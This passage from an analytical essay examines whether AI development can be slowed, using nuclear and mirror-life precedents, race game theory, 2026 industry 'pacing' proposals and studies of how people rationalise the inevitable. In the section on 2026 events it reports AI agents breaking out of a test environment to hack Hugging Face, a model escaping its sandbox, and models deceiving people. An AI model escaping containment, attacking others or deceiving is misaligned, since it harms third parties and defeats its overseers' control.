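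Giving up powerful AI might also work only if every possible builder complies. AI Impacts notes that the risks of most past technologies grew with the number of copies, so two nuclear power stations are about twice as worrying as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. By that standard, the nuclear record is much less encouraging. If 38 governments each have a 74 percent chance of giving up a programme and decide independently, the chance that all of them give it up is about 1 in 100,000. With only three governments, it is 40 percent. Governments watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but the number of possible builders still matters a great deal.

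AI also lacks some features that made restraint easier with earlier technologies. Maas thought in 2022 that three of these were absent or weaker for AI: long development programmes that offer no profit until the end, a single institution in charge, and public dislike. The first two are still absent or weaker, since companies sell each model while developing the next and several companies compete. AI Impacts adds that a taboo is harder to establish once thousands of people have built careers in a field. *AI is already here* (Research Communities by Springer Nature, 2026) similarly argues that societies rarely negotiate the terms of a technology before it has become part of everyday life.

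No past case combines AI's commercial value with its military value. Nuclear technology as a whole is the closest, since it provides both electricity and bombs. Governments have spread nuclear power while limiting nuclear weapons because ordinary power stations run on uranium enriched to about 5 percent, bombs generally need about 90 percent, and inspectors can measure the difference. Nobody has found such a clear boundary for AI. A model that can design better drugs may also be able to design better weapons.

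Grace argues that choosing not to build a system that would probably destroy its builders takes no more self-denial than choosing not to build a useless machine. But this is a reason to expect restraint only if all the possible builders agree about the danger, since otherwise the most optimistic of them may go ahead.

### Mirror life

Biologists are now attempting this kind of restraint with mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two forms, like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Antibodies might not work against it, and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not recognise it, so it could spread through people, crops and wild animals. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (RAND, 2026) says scientists might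 be able to create one in the next ten to thirty years.

Some of the people who raised the alarm about mirror bacteria had wanted to make them. Bhat (2025), in *Scientists Got $4 Million to Build a Doomsday Weapon (And Then Stopped)*, describes how Kate Adamala and three colleagues won a US National Science Foundation grant in 2019. Adamala stopped her research after months of conversations with other scientists. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that an international group of scientists called for a moratorium and a public debate in December 2024. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the group doesn't believe anyone is still trying to make mirror bacteria, and that several American funders have said they won't fund such work.

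Governments have begun to act as well. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) issued a policy on life-science research so risky that it "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". According to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), the policy bars federal money for mirror-life research, and those who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. But no government has passed a law against mirror-life research itself, and the White House would need Congress to regulate privately funded work. The policy also sets up a group to monitor AI's use in biology but doesn't ban that use in dangerous projects, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

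Some scientists disagree that mirror life is an emergency. The biochemist David Perrin says in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that the evidence that mirror bacteria would evade the immune system is weak, and that several common antibiotics should still work on them. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror organisms are far beyond current science. He and others think a broad moratorium on early research would be premature and could deprive patients of new medicines.

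If the restraint on mirror life holds, it will be only weak evidence against the determinists, because their theory predicts restraint when a good substitute exists. Sebastian Oehm, one of the scientists who warned about mirror life, told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are very dangerous and not very useful. Drug companies can get the molecules without the bacteria, so they have a very good substitute. If somebody builds a mirror bacterium anyway, that will be much stronger evidence for the determinists, because people will have failed to give up something that hardly anybody needed.

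The mirror ribosome is a harder test. A ribosome is the part of a cell that assembles proteins, and a mirror version would make useful mirror molecules much easier to manufacture. It would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Scientists disagree about whether to allow it. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, would prefer that nobody made one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. Oehm warns against drawing the line just before disaster, because then even a small violation puts everyone at risk, and says that research is already eroding some of the possible lines.

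## Does the race between companies and states leave room to slow down?

Kate Adamala could abandon mirror bacteria without worrying that a rival would get rich by making them. Presidents and heads of AI companies who consider slowing down do have to worry about rivals. Whether it makes sense for them to slow down depends on what each would gain by racing while the others held back, and on what each expects the others to do.

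### Two games that are easy to confuse

Suppose two companies, Alpha and Beta, must each decide whether to slow down or race towards superhuman AI. The table gives invented payoffs, with Alpha's first.

| | Beta slows down | Beta races |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Alpha races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies do best if both slow down, because they then have time to make the technology safe. Let q be the chance, in Alpha's opinion, that Beta will slow down. Alpha can then expect

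- 4q from slowing down,
- 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q from racing.

Slowing down is better if 4q > 2 + q, so q has to be more than two thirds. If Alpha is 70 percent sure that Beta will slow down, it expects 2.8 from slowing and 2.7 from racing. At 60 percent, it expects 2.4 from slowing and 2.6 from racing.

If each company thinks the other is only 60 percent likely to slow down, both race and get 2, although both would rather have slowed down together and got 4. Their distrust then proves correct. If each had thought the other was 70 percent likely to slow down, both would have slowed down, and their trust would have proved correct too. Believing that a race is inevitable can therefore bring it about. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if none of them runs off after a hare.

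If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, Alpha expects 2 + 3q from racing, which is more than the 4q it expects from slowing down for every possible q. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't help, because Alpha should race even if it is certain that Beta will slow down.

People often use the name "prisoner's dilemma" for trust dilemmas too. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview that the Council on Foreign Relations published in September 2026, Connor Martin says that AI companies see themselves in "a kind of prisoner's dilemma". He says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But in a real prisoner's dilemma, that assurance wouldn't help, because a company that was sure its rival would slow down would still race. If assurance is what they lack, they are in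 a trust dilemma, which is much more hopeful because each would slow down if it were sure the other would too.

The threshold of two thirds depends on the payoffs. If slowing down alone were worth 1 instead of 0, perhaps because safety-minded customers stayed loyal, a one-half chance that Beta would slow down would be enough. The number of rivals also matters. Martin counts four top companies. If slowing down is worthwhile only when all three of a company's rivals do the same, and they decide independently, the company has to be at least 87 percent sure of each. With ten rivals, it would have to be 96 percent sure of each.

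Alpha may not know how highly Beta values racing alone. If Alpha thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that Beta values it at 5, Alpha should race, even if Beta actually values it at 3 and has the same doubts about Alpha.

A government can remove the need for trust between companies under its authority. If it imposes a fine of 2.5 on any company that races, then even in the prisoner's dilemma racing alone is worth only 2.5 and racing together is worth −0.5. Slowing down is then best whatever the other company does. No one can fine the United States or China in the same way, so the problem is harder between states.

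Companies and states also make this choice over and over, which gives them another way out. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma every month, and there is a chance d each month that the game continues for another. Everyone agrees to slow down, and to race for ever after if anyone cheats. A cheat gains 1 a month until the others notice, then loses 2 a month. If noticing takes k months, cheating doesn't pay as long as

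dᵏ > 1/3.

The others have ten months to catch a cheat if d is 0.9, but only one if d is 0.5. Inspection therefore has to be quickest when the race may be nearly over. And if the winner could use superhuman AI to end the game for good, getting caught afterwards wouldn't matter to it.

### Whether AI is a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reject the idea that the United States should race to build superintelligence to gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that the assumptions that make winning look attractive also make the race very dangerous. If superintelligence would give such an advantage, a country about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack or sabotage the country about to win. A hurried project is also more likely to lose control of what it builds, and a government that won could use its new power against its own democracy.

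Suppose that slowing down together is worth 4, and that winning alone is worth 10 if the winner keeps control of its AI and −10 if it doesn't. If the chance of losing control is p, winning is worth 10 − 20p, which is less than 4 once p is more than 30 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent thinks winning is worth 9 and sees a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who puts it at 40 percent thinks winning is worth 2 and sees a trust dilemma. They may agree completely about their rivals and disagree only about how hard it is to control AI.

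The weakness of Katzke and Futerman's argument is that they assume governments are rational and understand what superintelligence would mean. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to value winning the race any less. Governments that do see the danger would then face a rival that gains from racing, and might have to race as well.

The best-known case for racing is *Situational Awareness* (2024), in which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will decide the military balance and that a dictatorship could use it to rule permanently. If he is right, the payoff for slowing down alone in the trust dilemma above would be much lower than 0. If it were −6, Alpha would have to be 89 percent sure that Beta would slow down too before doing so itself. A government could therefore sincerely prefer a joint slowdown and still have good reason to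 race.

Aschenbrenner also argues that a large lead leaves room for caution, because a country two years ahead can spend some months on safety without being overtaken. This is true, but the leader has to be willing to use its lead for safety, and its efforts to get ahead encourage everyone else to hurry. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic hopes to lead the industry and set an example on safety that others will copy, but Mowshowitz replies that others copy the racing too, and that this is a bad trade-off if Anthropic's own safety standards are inadequate.

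Talk about a race can also change what people expect of their rivals. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the dangers of describing AI as a race from the dangers of an actual race and of somebody winning it. Describing AI as a race can make careful discussion of safety harder, and it can start a race where there was none. In the example, if Alpha is 75 percent sure that Beta will slow down and a belligerent speech lowers that to 60 percent, Alpha switches from slowing down to racing.

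Something similar happened in 1960, when John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961, American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had only a few long-range missiles, but the United States went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles. However, a warning about a race can also be accurate, and if Beta really is racing, Alpha is better off knowing.

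### From "inevitable" to "pacing"

The events of 2026 give some evidence about which game the companies are in. In January, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". He thought slowing down substantially was unrealistic because authoritarian countries would carry on if democratic ones stopped. Quartz reported that he called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap".

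In June, by contrast, Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. All the leading laboratories would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think the call was genuine, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

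In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter asking the US government to build the means to pace development, which means deliberately slowing improvement in the most capable models without stopping it. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood that month to a motor race under a yellow flag, when nobody may overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

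By early September, OpenAI was openly asking for help, as Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) described a staff meeting at which Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories.

Then, on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The other was his fear that within six to twelve months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

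Amodei had seen little point in the 2023 calls for a pause, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. By 2026, models could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn a great deal from them. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if people used the time well.

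His plan had three steps:

- Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, in ways that each side could verify.

Martin reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him within a day. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman thought the shift towards safety would be worth its cost.

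In either game, a company has a reason to call for a slowdown, so these calls don't show that the companies were in a trust dilemma all along and had finally noticed. In the table, a racing Alpha gets 3 if Beta slows down and only 2 if it doesn't, so Alpha wants Beta to slow down whatever Alpha itself plans to do. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). If players would want to encourage trust whether or not they deserved it, we learn very little from their promises and more from actions that take money or time.

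### What governments did

The companies also needed the government's permission, because American competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to limit what they produce, even for the sake of safety. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that Amodei asked Washington for a waiver.

President Trump responded on 13 September. He said that "whoever wins with AI wins", and that although guardrails were possible, "negative forces" were warning of things that wouldn't happen. The next day, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with him that people were too alarmed. Katzke and Futerman's argument fails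 for a leader who dismisses the risks in this way.

Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He was criticizing their business sense, but if the regulation would bankrupt them, asking for it is a sign that they meant what they said. It is a weaker sign if the rules would hurt their competitors more.

Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought major legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a serious incident, because Congress was divided and inactive. Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day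 of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, but at the same event he backed a rapid expansion of data centres.

The accord therefore didn't slow anything down, though its independent audits could make a later slowdown easier to verify. In a trust dilemma, Alpha needs an auditor who can report that Beta has slowed down. But these auditors will have nothing to report about pace, because the companies haven't promised to reduce it.

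The United States and China did take one small step together when the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay on pacing. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, though it wouldn't limit anyone's research. It is also easier for governments to negotiate when they already talk to each other.

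### What had slowed down by December

That second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), came out on 30 November. In it, Amodei wrote that how large the risk was depended on what AI's builders and governments chose to do, and he rejected the idea that building AI was like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". So by the end of the year, he thought people could choose how fast and how safely to develop AI but could not, in practice, prevent its arrival.

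He now wanted legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the proposals, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government or licensed testers could block a release or a training run, and outside evaluators would work inside each company. If a model passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety, the company couldn't train it further or release it. Companies would also have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to build the next one, and Amodei suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

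Anthropic had already begun some of this on its own. It announced a 14-day version of the waiting period, during which it would use a new frontier model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. The company wanted the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. According to Parekh, it also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better ways to detect misuse, and was moving more than a hundred technical staff to safety work. Amodei described these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

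A two-week waiting period is short, but it matters more as AI speeds up research. A 14-day wait makes a four-month development cycle 12 percent longer, but it would add 47 percent if AI shortened the work to one month. However fast research became, a company could complete at most 26 cycles a year if it had to wait 14 days before each one, or four if it had to wait 90 days. But a waiting period doesn't limit how much better each model is than the last, so companies might respond by making bigger jumps.

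Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is better evidence of sincerity than any of the essays. But only one company delayed, and it did so for security work it may have needed to do anyway. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice.

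The same problem affects OpenAI's pause in August. It followed a dangerous failure, so the company had reasons of its own to stop. By 11 September it had launched a new model, GPT-6 Astra, which was so popular that OpenAI ran short of computing power. The company then stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, which slowed sales rather than research.

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a short commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) quotes their two principles, that the limits should be "evolving" and that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold of capability.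 Downes thinks this is a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the second principle, which could stop a company without adequate safeguards, but much depends on who decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

### Money and the question of who decides

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. He thinks that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", but he doesn't want Amodei to be in charge of it. He believes Amodei's concern is sincere but comes second to business, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. In his view, all the September proposals would benefit Anthropic, and the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

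Karpf's most specific objection is about the evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that the law requires bank supervisors and that regulators can impose heavy fines. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and that an evaluator who sits at the next desk and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one. He expects the evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at Enron.

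This matters because the case for verified slowing depends on someone outside the company noticing when it cheats. If evaluators can't be trusted, rivals learn nothing from their reports. Amodei's second essay partly answers the objection, since he now wants the law to require evaluators and to let government or licensed testers block a training run. Karpf would probably still want lawmakers to write the rules with less help from the industry.

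Money also affects what the companies can promise. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), which summarises an annual report by the investor Nathan Benaich, says that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from about $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by late summer. When Martin spoke in September, both companies were preparing to go public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, and shares in AI companies had just fallen on the news that their leaders wanted to slow down. Martin adds that AI investment could make up as much as 2.5 percent of American GDP in 2027, so a slowdown would also hurt the wider economy.

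Yet investors don't always punish caution. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's IPO. Anthropic went ahead with its own in November, and its shares later dipped below their $83 offer price. On the day it announced the six-week delay and the waiting period, they rose about 8 percent to $98.85. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have liked the security work rather than the delay, but the rise counts against the idea that markets make any delay impossible.

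Martin suggests another reason the companies prefer pacing to a pause. He describes "a collective fatalism in the industry", a belief that if a technology is possible, someone will eventually invent it. He says people who accept this will think an indefinite pause impractical and hope instead to slow development just enough to get safeguards in place. The belief may be true over centuries, but it doesn't rule out a pause of ten or twenty years. It may also help cause what it predicts, because a company that thinks all its rivals are fatalists will expect them to race, and in a trust dilemma that is reason enough to race as well.

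### Chips, copies and better algorithms

Whether a slowdown could work also depends on how many organisations would have to join it. According to PyTorchKR's summary, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead frontier AI development. All three rely on a narrow supply chain. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can supply. A few governments acting together could therefore limit the world's supply of new chips, which they could never have done with encryption software.

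The companies just behind the frontier are harder to restrain. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that the United States rarely leads China by more than six to twelve months. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that models anyone can download are also only months behind the best closed ones.

These gaps limit how long the leaders could slow down alone. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and halve their speed, while Chinese companies carry on as before. After a year, the Chinese companies catch up, and the Americans are six months behind where they would otherwise have been. Leaders can delay themselves by the length of their lead before someone overtakes them, so a twelve-month lead would allow a twelve-month delay. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is at or beyond that limit, so China would have to slow down too.

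China might slow down by agreement or because it couldn't get enough chips, and Amodei wants to pursue both. Export controls on chips make it safer for the United States to slow down, because they reduce the chance that China overtakes it. But Chinese officials may see them as proof that the United States is trying to win, which would make them less willing to trust any offer to slow down together. China might also slow down somewhat without an agreement or a chip shortage. Companies that are catching up often learn from the leaders' published methods and from their models' answers, so they would have less to learn from if the leaders slowed.

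Better algorithms are a more serious problem for any limit based on computing power, because they let a company get more from the same chips. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI helping to make them.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, if a government limited each training run to 10²⁶ operations (single calculations), a company could after two years train a model as capable as one that would have needed 36 times as many operations at the start. To hold capability steady, the government would have to cut the limit to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. More companies could afford runs of that size, so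 the government would have to monitor more of them each year.

Governments could limit capability instead, but it is hard to measure reliably. OpenAI proposes using perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Lorica points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, did about equally well on this kind of measure after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Anthropic warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and that they could use the delay to invent better training methods.

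Computing power still matters because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A company that faces a limit on the size of each training run can use its spare chips to look for ways around the limit. If the limit applied to the total number of chips it owned, the company would have to choose between training a bigger model and searching for a better algorithm.

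## How belief in inevitability changes decisions

Limits on chips or training runs would need years of political support, and people rarely campaign for something they think is bound to fail. Borretti argued that belief in inevitability distorts reasoning, using imagined executives and officials as examples. Psychologists have tested on real people the related idea that we talk ourselves into liking whatever we expect to happen.

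### Sour grapes and sweet lemons

*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University in the week before the American presidential election of November 2000. Each person first read one of five forecasts attributed to experts, which ranged from an eight-point win for Al Gore to an eight-point win for George W. Bush. They then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be, from 1 to 9.

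Republicans liked the idea of a Bush presidency more when they had read that he was ahead, and they minded a Gore presidency less when they had read that Gore was ahead. Democrats liked Gore less when he seemed to be losing and Bush slightly more when he seemed to be winning, though the result for Bush could more easily have been chance. People who supported neither party showed no such pattern. Kay and colleagues call it "sour grapes" when people play down something they wanted but probably won't get, and "sweet lemons" when they come to like something unwelcome that looks likely.

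In a second experiment, 203 Stanford students read that there was a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance that their tuition fees would change. The likelier a large change was, the more desirable students rated it, even when it was an increase. Likelihood made no difference to how they rated small changes. So people seem to rationalise likely outcomes only when those outcomes matter to them, as superhuman AI would to anyone who takes it seriously.

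But although the students disliked the increase less, they still didn't prefer higher fees to lower ones. Only about 17 students read each version of the statement, and nobody was told that a change was certain. The experiment shows that likelihood affects attitudes, but it doesn't test belief in inevitability.

### A certain ban and a probable one

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, tested the effect of certainty. They told 76 students that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government would definitely lower the limits. A third read that the government would lower them if a majority of officials voted for it, and that they probably would.

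Compared with the students who read nothing more, those who thought the new limits were certain liked them better, and those who thought they were only probable liked them less. Nearly all the difference came from students who often drove in the city.

Laurin and colleagues then asked 258 Americans about a ban on using a phone while driving. Those who read that the ban was certain said that being able to use a phone while driving mattered less to them, while those who read that officials might vote the ban down said it mattered more, even when the chance of that was "quite small". Half the participants read about a ban in India instead, and their attitudes hardly changed. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that people assume an unopposed law must be sensible.

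These results are hard to reconcile with the tuition results. Students disliked a fee increase less when it was 80 percent likely than when it was 20 percent likely, but people resisted a very likely phone ban about as much as a somewhat likely one. Perhaps people resist losing a freedom in a way they don't resist losing money.

If the pattern holds for AI, moving from "almost certain" to "certain" could affect public opposition more than moving from 50 to 90 percent. Executives who call AGI inevitable would then discourage resistance, while a credible plan for stopping it would encourage people to resist. Laurin and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the Middle Eastern uprisings of the time, in which people who had put up with their rulers rose up after seeing similar regimes fall. They also warn that some restrictions may be too sudden or abhorrent for anyone to rationalise, and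 people who expect superhuman AI to kill them may be unable to rationalise it.

The evidence is thin, however. Each speed-limit group had only about 25 students, and the resistance to the uncertain limit narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of either paper. In a related experiment, *Turning Restriction Into Change* compared a voluntary environmental scheme with two mandatory versions. People resented the mandatory versions slightly more, but the differences could be due to chance. With only about 110 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

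### What changes on the day

Laurin's later paper, *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), reports three field studies of how attitudes change when something people already expect takes effect. The smallest concerned San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, she surveyed 29 residents just before the ban began and 50 others the following week, and the second group viewed it more favourably.

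In the second study, 248 smokers in Ontario reported how much of their smoking they did in places where a new law was about to ban it, such as parks and restaurant patios. Laurin asked 127 of them again just before the law took effect, and their answers hadn't changed. The other 121 answered again just after it took effect, and remembered smoking less in those places than they had said at first.

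In the third study, 621 Americans gave their opinion of Donald Trump in December 2016 and again within three days after his January inauguration. Nearly twice as many people had become more positive as had become more negative. Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports the same pattern even among people who had preferred another candidate or thought he performed badly at the ceremony. The change seemed to depend on how real his presidency now felt to them.

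Everyone had known for weeks that Trump would take office, so certainty had not produced the whole effect. Laurin concludes that polls taken before a policy begins overestimate the opposition it will meet. If people respond to superhuman AI in the same way, their attitudes might soften most after it arrives, whatever they had said about its inevitability. That would be a problem if superhuman AI were reversible only in its early years, because people might stop wanting to reverse it while they still could.

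Three days is a short time, though. New presidents are often popular at first, and Trump's approval ratings fell within months. The effect also varies by issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade*, but that the Court's ruling on same-sex marriage changed attitudes less.

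### What the public expects and what it wants

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all intellectual tasks. Sixty-seven percent expected someone to develop it, and 23 percent expected something to prevent it. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 49 percent in the same survey expected it within five years.

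Most people who expected it did not seem resigned to it. Nearly three quarters of all respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, and almost two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. Bryson Gillette also tested how much people knew about what AI could already do:

| Score on the test | Expect superhuman AI to be developed | Expect it to be prevented | Think possible human extinction is a good reason not to develop it |
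|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 15% | 79% |
| Moderate | 66% | 24% | 65% |
| Low | 54% | 31% | 48% |

The high scorers were the most worried, but they should have been the least worried if expecting superhuman AI made people accept it. The answers of people who described their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert also ran against that prediction. They were less likely than average to expect superhuman AI, at 59 percent, but unusually likely to support unrestricted development. These are only correlations. The high scorers might have been even more opposed if they had thought someone could stop superhuman AI.

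The survey also doesn't show how many people think superhuman AI is inevitable, because its question was only about what they expected to happen. Some of the 23 percent were thinking of technical obstacles rather than laws. The Future of Life Institute, which published the survey, campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Respondents read a description of the technology and the controversy about it before they answered.

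Polls from autumn 2026 asked people what they wanted rather than what they thought possible. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30 percent of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. In the same poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards, even if they delayed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten thought the government should make keeping AI under human control a priority.

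In Britain, researchers at King's College London asked people about the AI they already encounter. Devlin (2026), in *Down with AI doom*, reports that 70 percent thought they would find it difficult or impossible to avoid. She says this feeling of powerlessness is making people resent technology companies more. That is nearly the opposite of rationalisation, though someone who can't avoid chatbots at work may still think Parliament could regulate them.

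There is little sign that expecting superhuman AI has led the public to accept it. The belief that it is inevitable may do more harm among the few people who decide what governments and companies will attempt, because they can rule out an option before anyone else considers it.

### When a small chance is worth trying for

Suppose a government can prepare for superhuman AI by training inspectors, protecting power grids and planning for unemployment. If it only prepares, the chance of a good outcome is 50 percent. It could also try to negotiate an international delay. If the attempt succeeds, the chance rises to 80 percent. If it fails, the chance falls to 45 percent, because the negotiations took time and money from the preparations.

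Let s be the probability that the attempt succeeds. With these invented numbers, trying is better when

0.80s + 0.45(1 − s) > 0.50,

which simplifies to s > 1/7, or about 14 percent.

An official who thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the attempt will fail should therefore still make it, because trying raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 52 percent. An official who thinks there is a 95 percent chance of failure should not, because trying would lower the chance of a good outcome to just under 47 percent. Both might call superhuman AI "basically inevitable", but only the second official's estimate is high enough to justify dropping the option.

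The threshold depends on how much harm a failure would do. If a failed attempt lowered the chance of a good outcome by only one percentage point, trying would be worthwhile with any chance of success above 3 percent. If failure lowered it by fifteen points, perhaps because a rival used the talks to catch up, the chance of success would need to be at least one in three. People who agree about the odds of success may therefore still disagree about whether to try, because they expect different amounts of harm from failure.

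Officials can underestimate or overestimate the chance of success. They give up nine percentage points if they never try when the true chance is 40 percent, and lose five if they try when it is zero.

The attempt's chance of success can also depend on who else believes it can succeed, as in the race between Alpha and Beta. Suppose the chance is 30 percent if a second government joins and 5 percent if it doesn't. The first government should try if it thinks the second is at least 37 percent likely to join.

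### Waiting to find out

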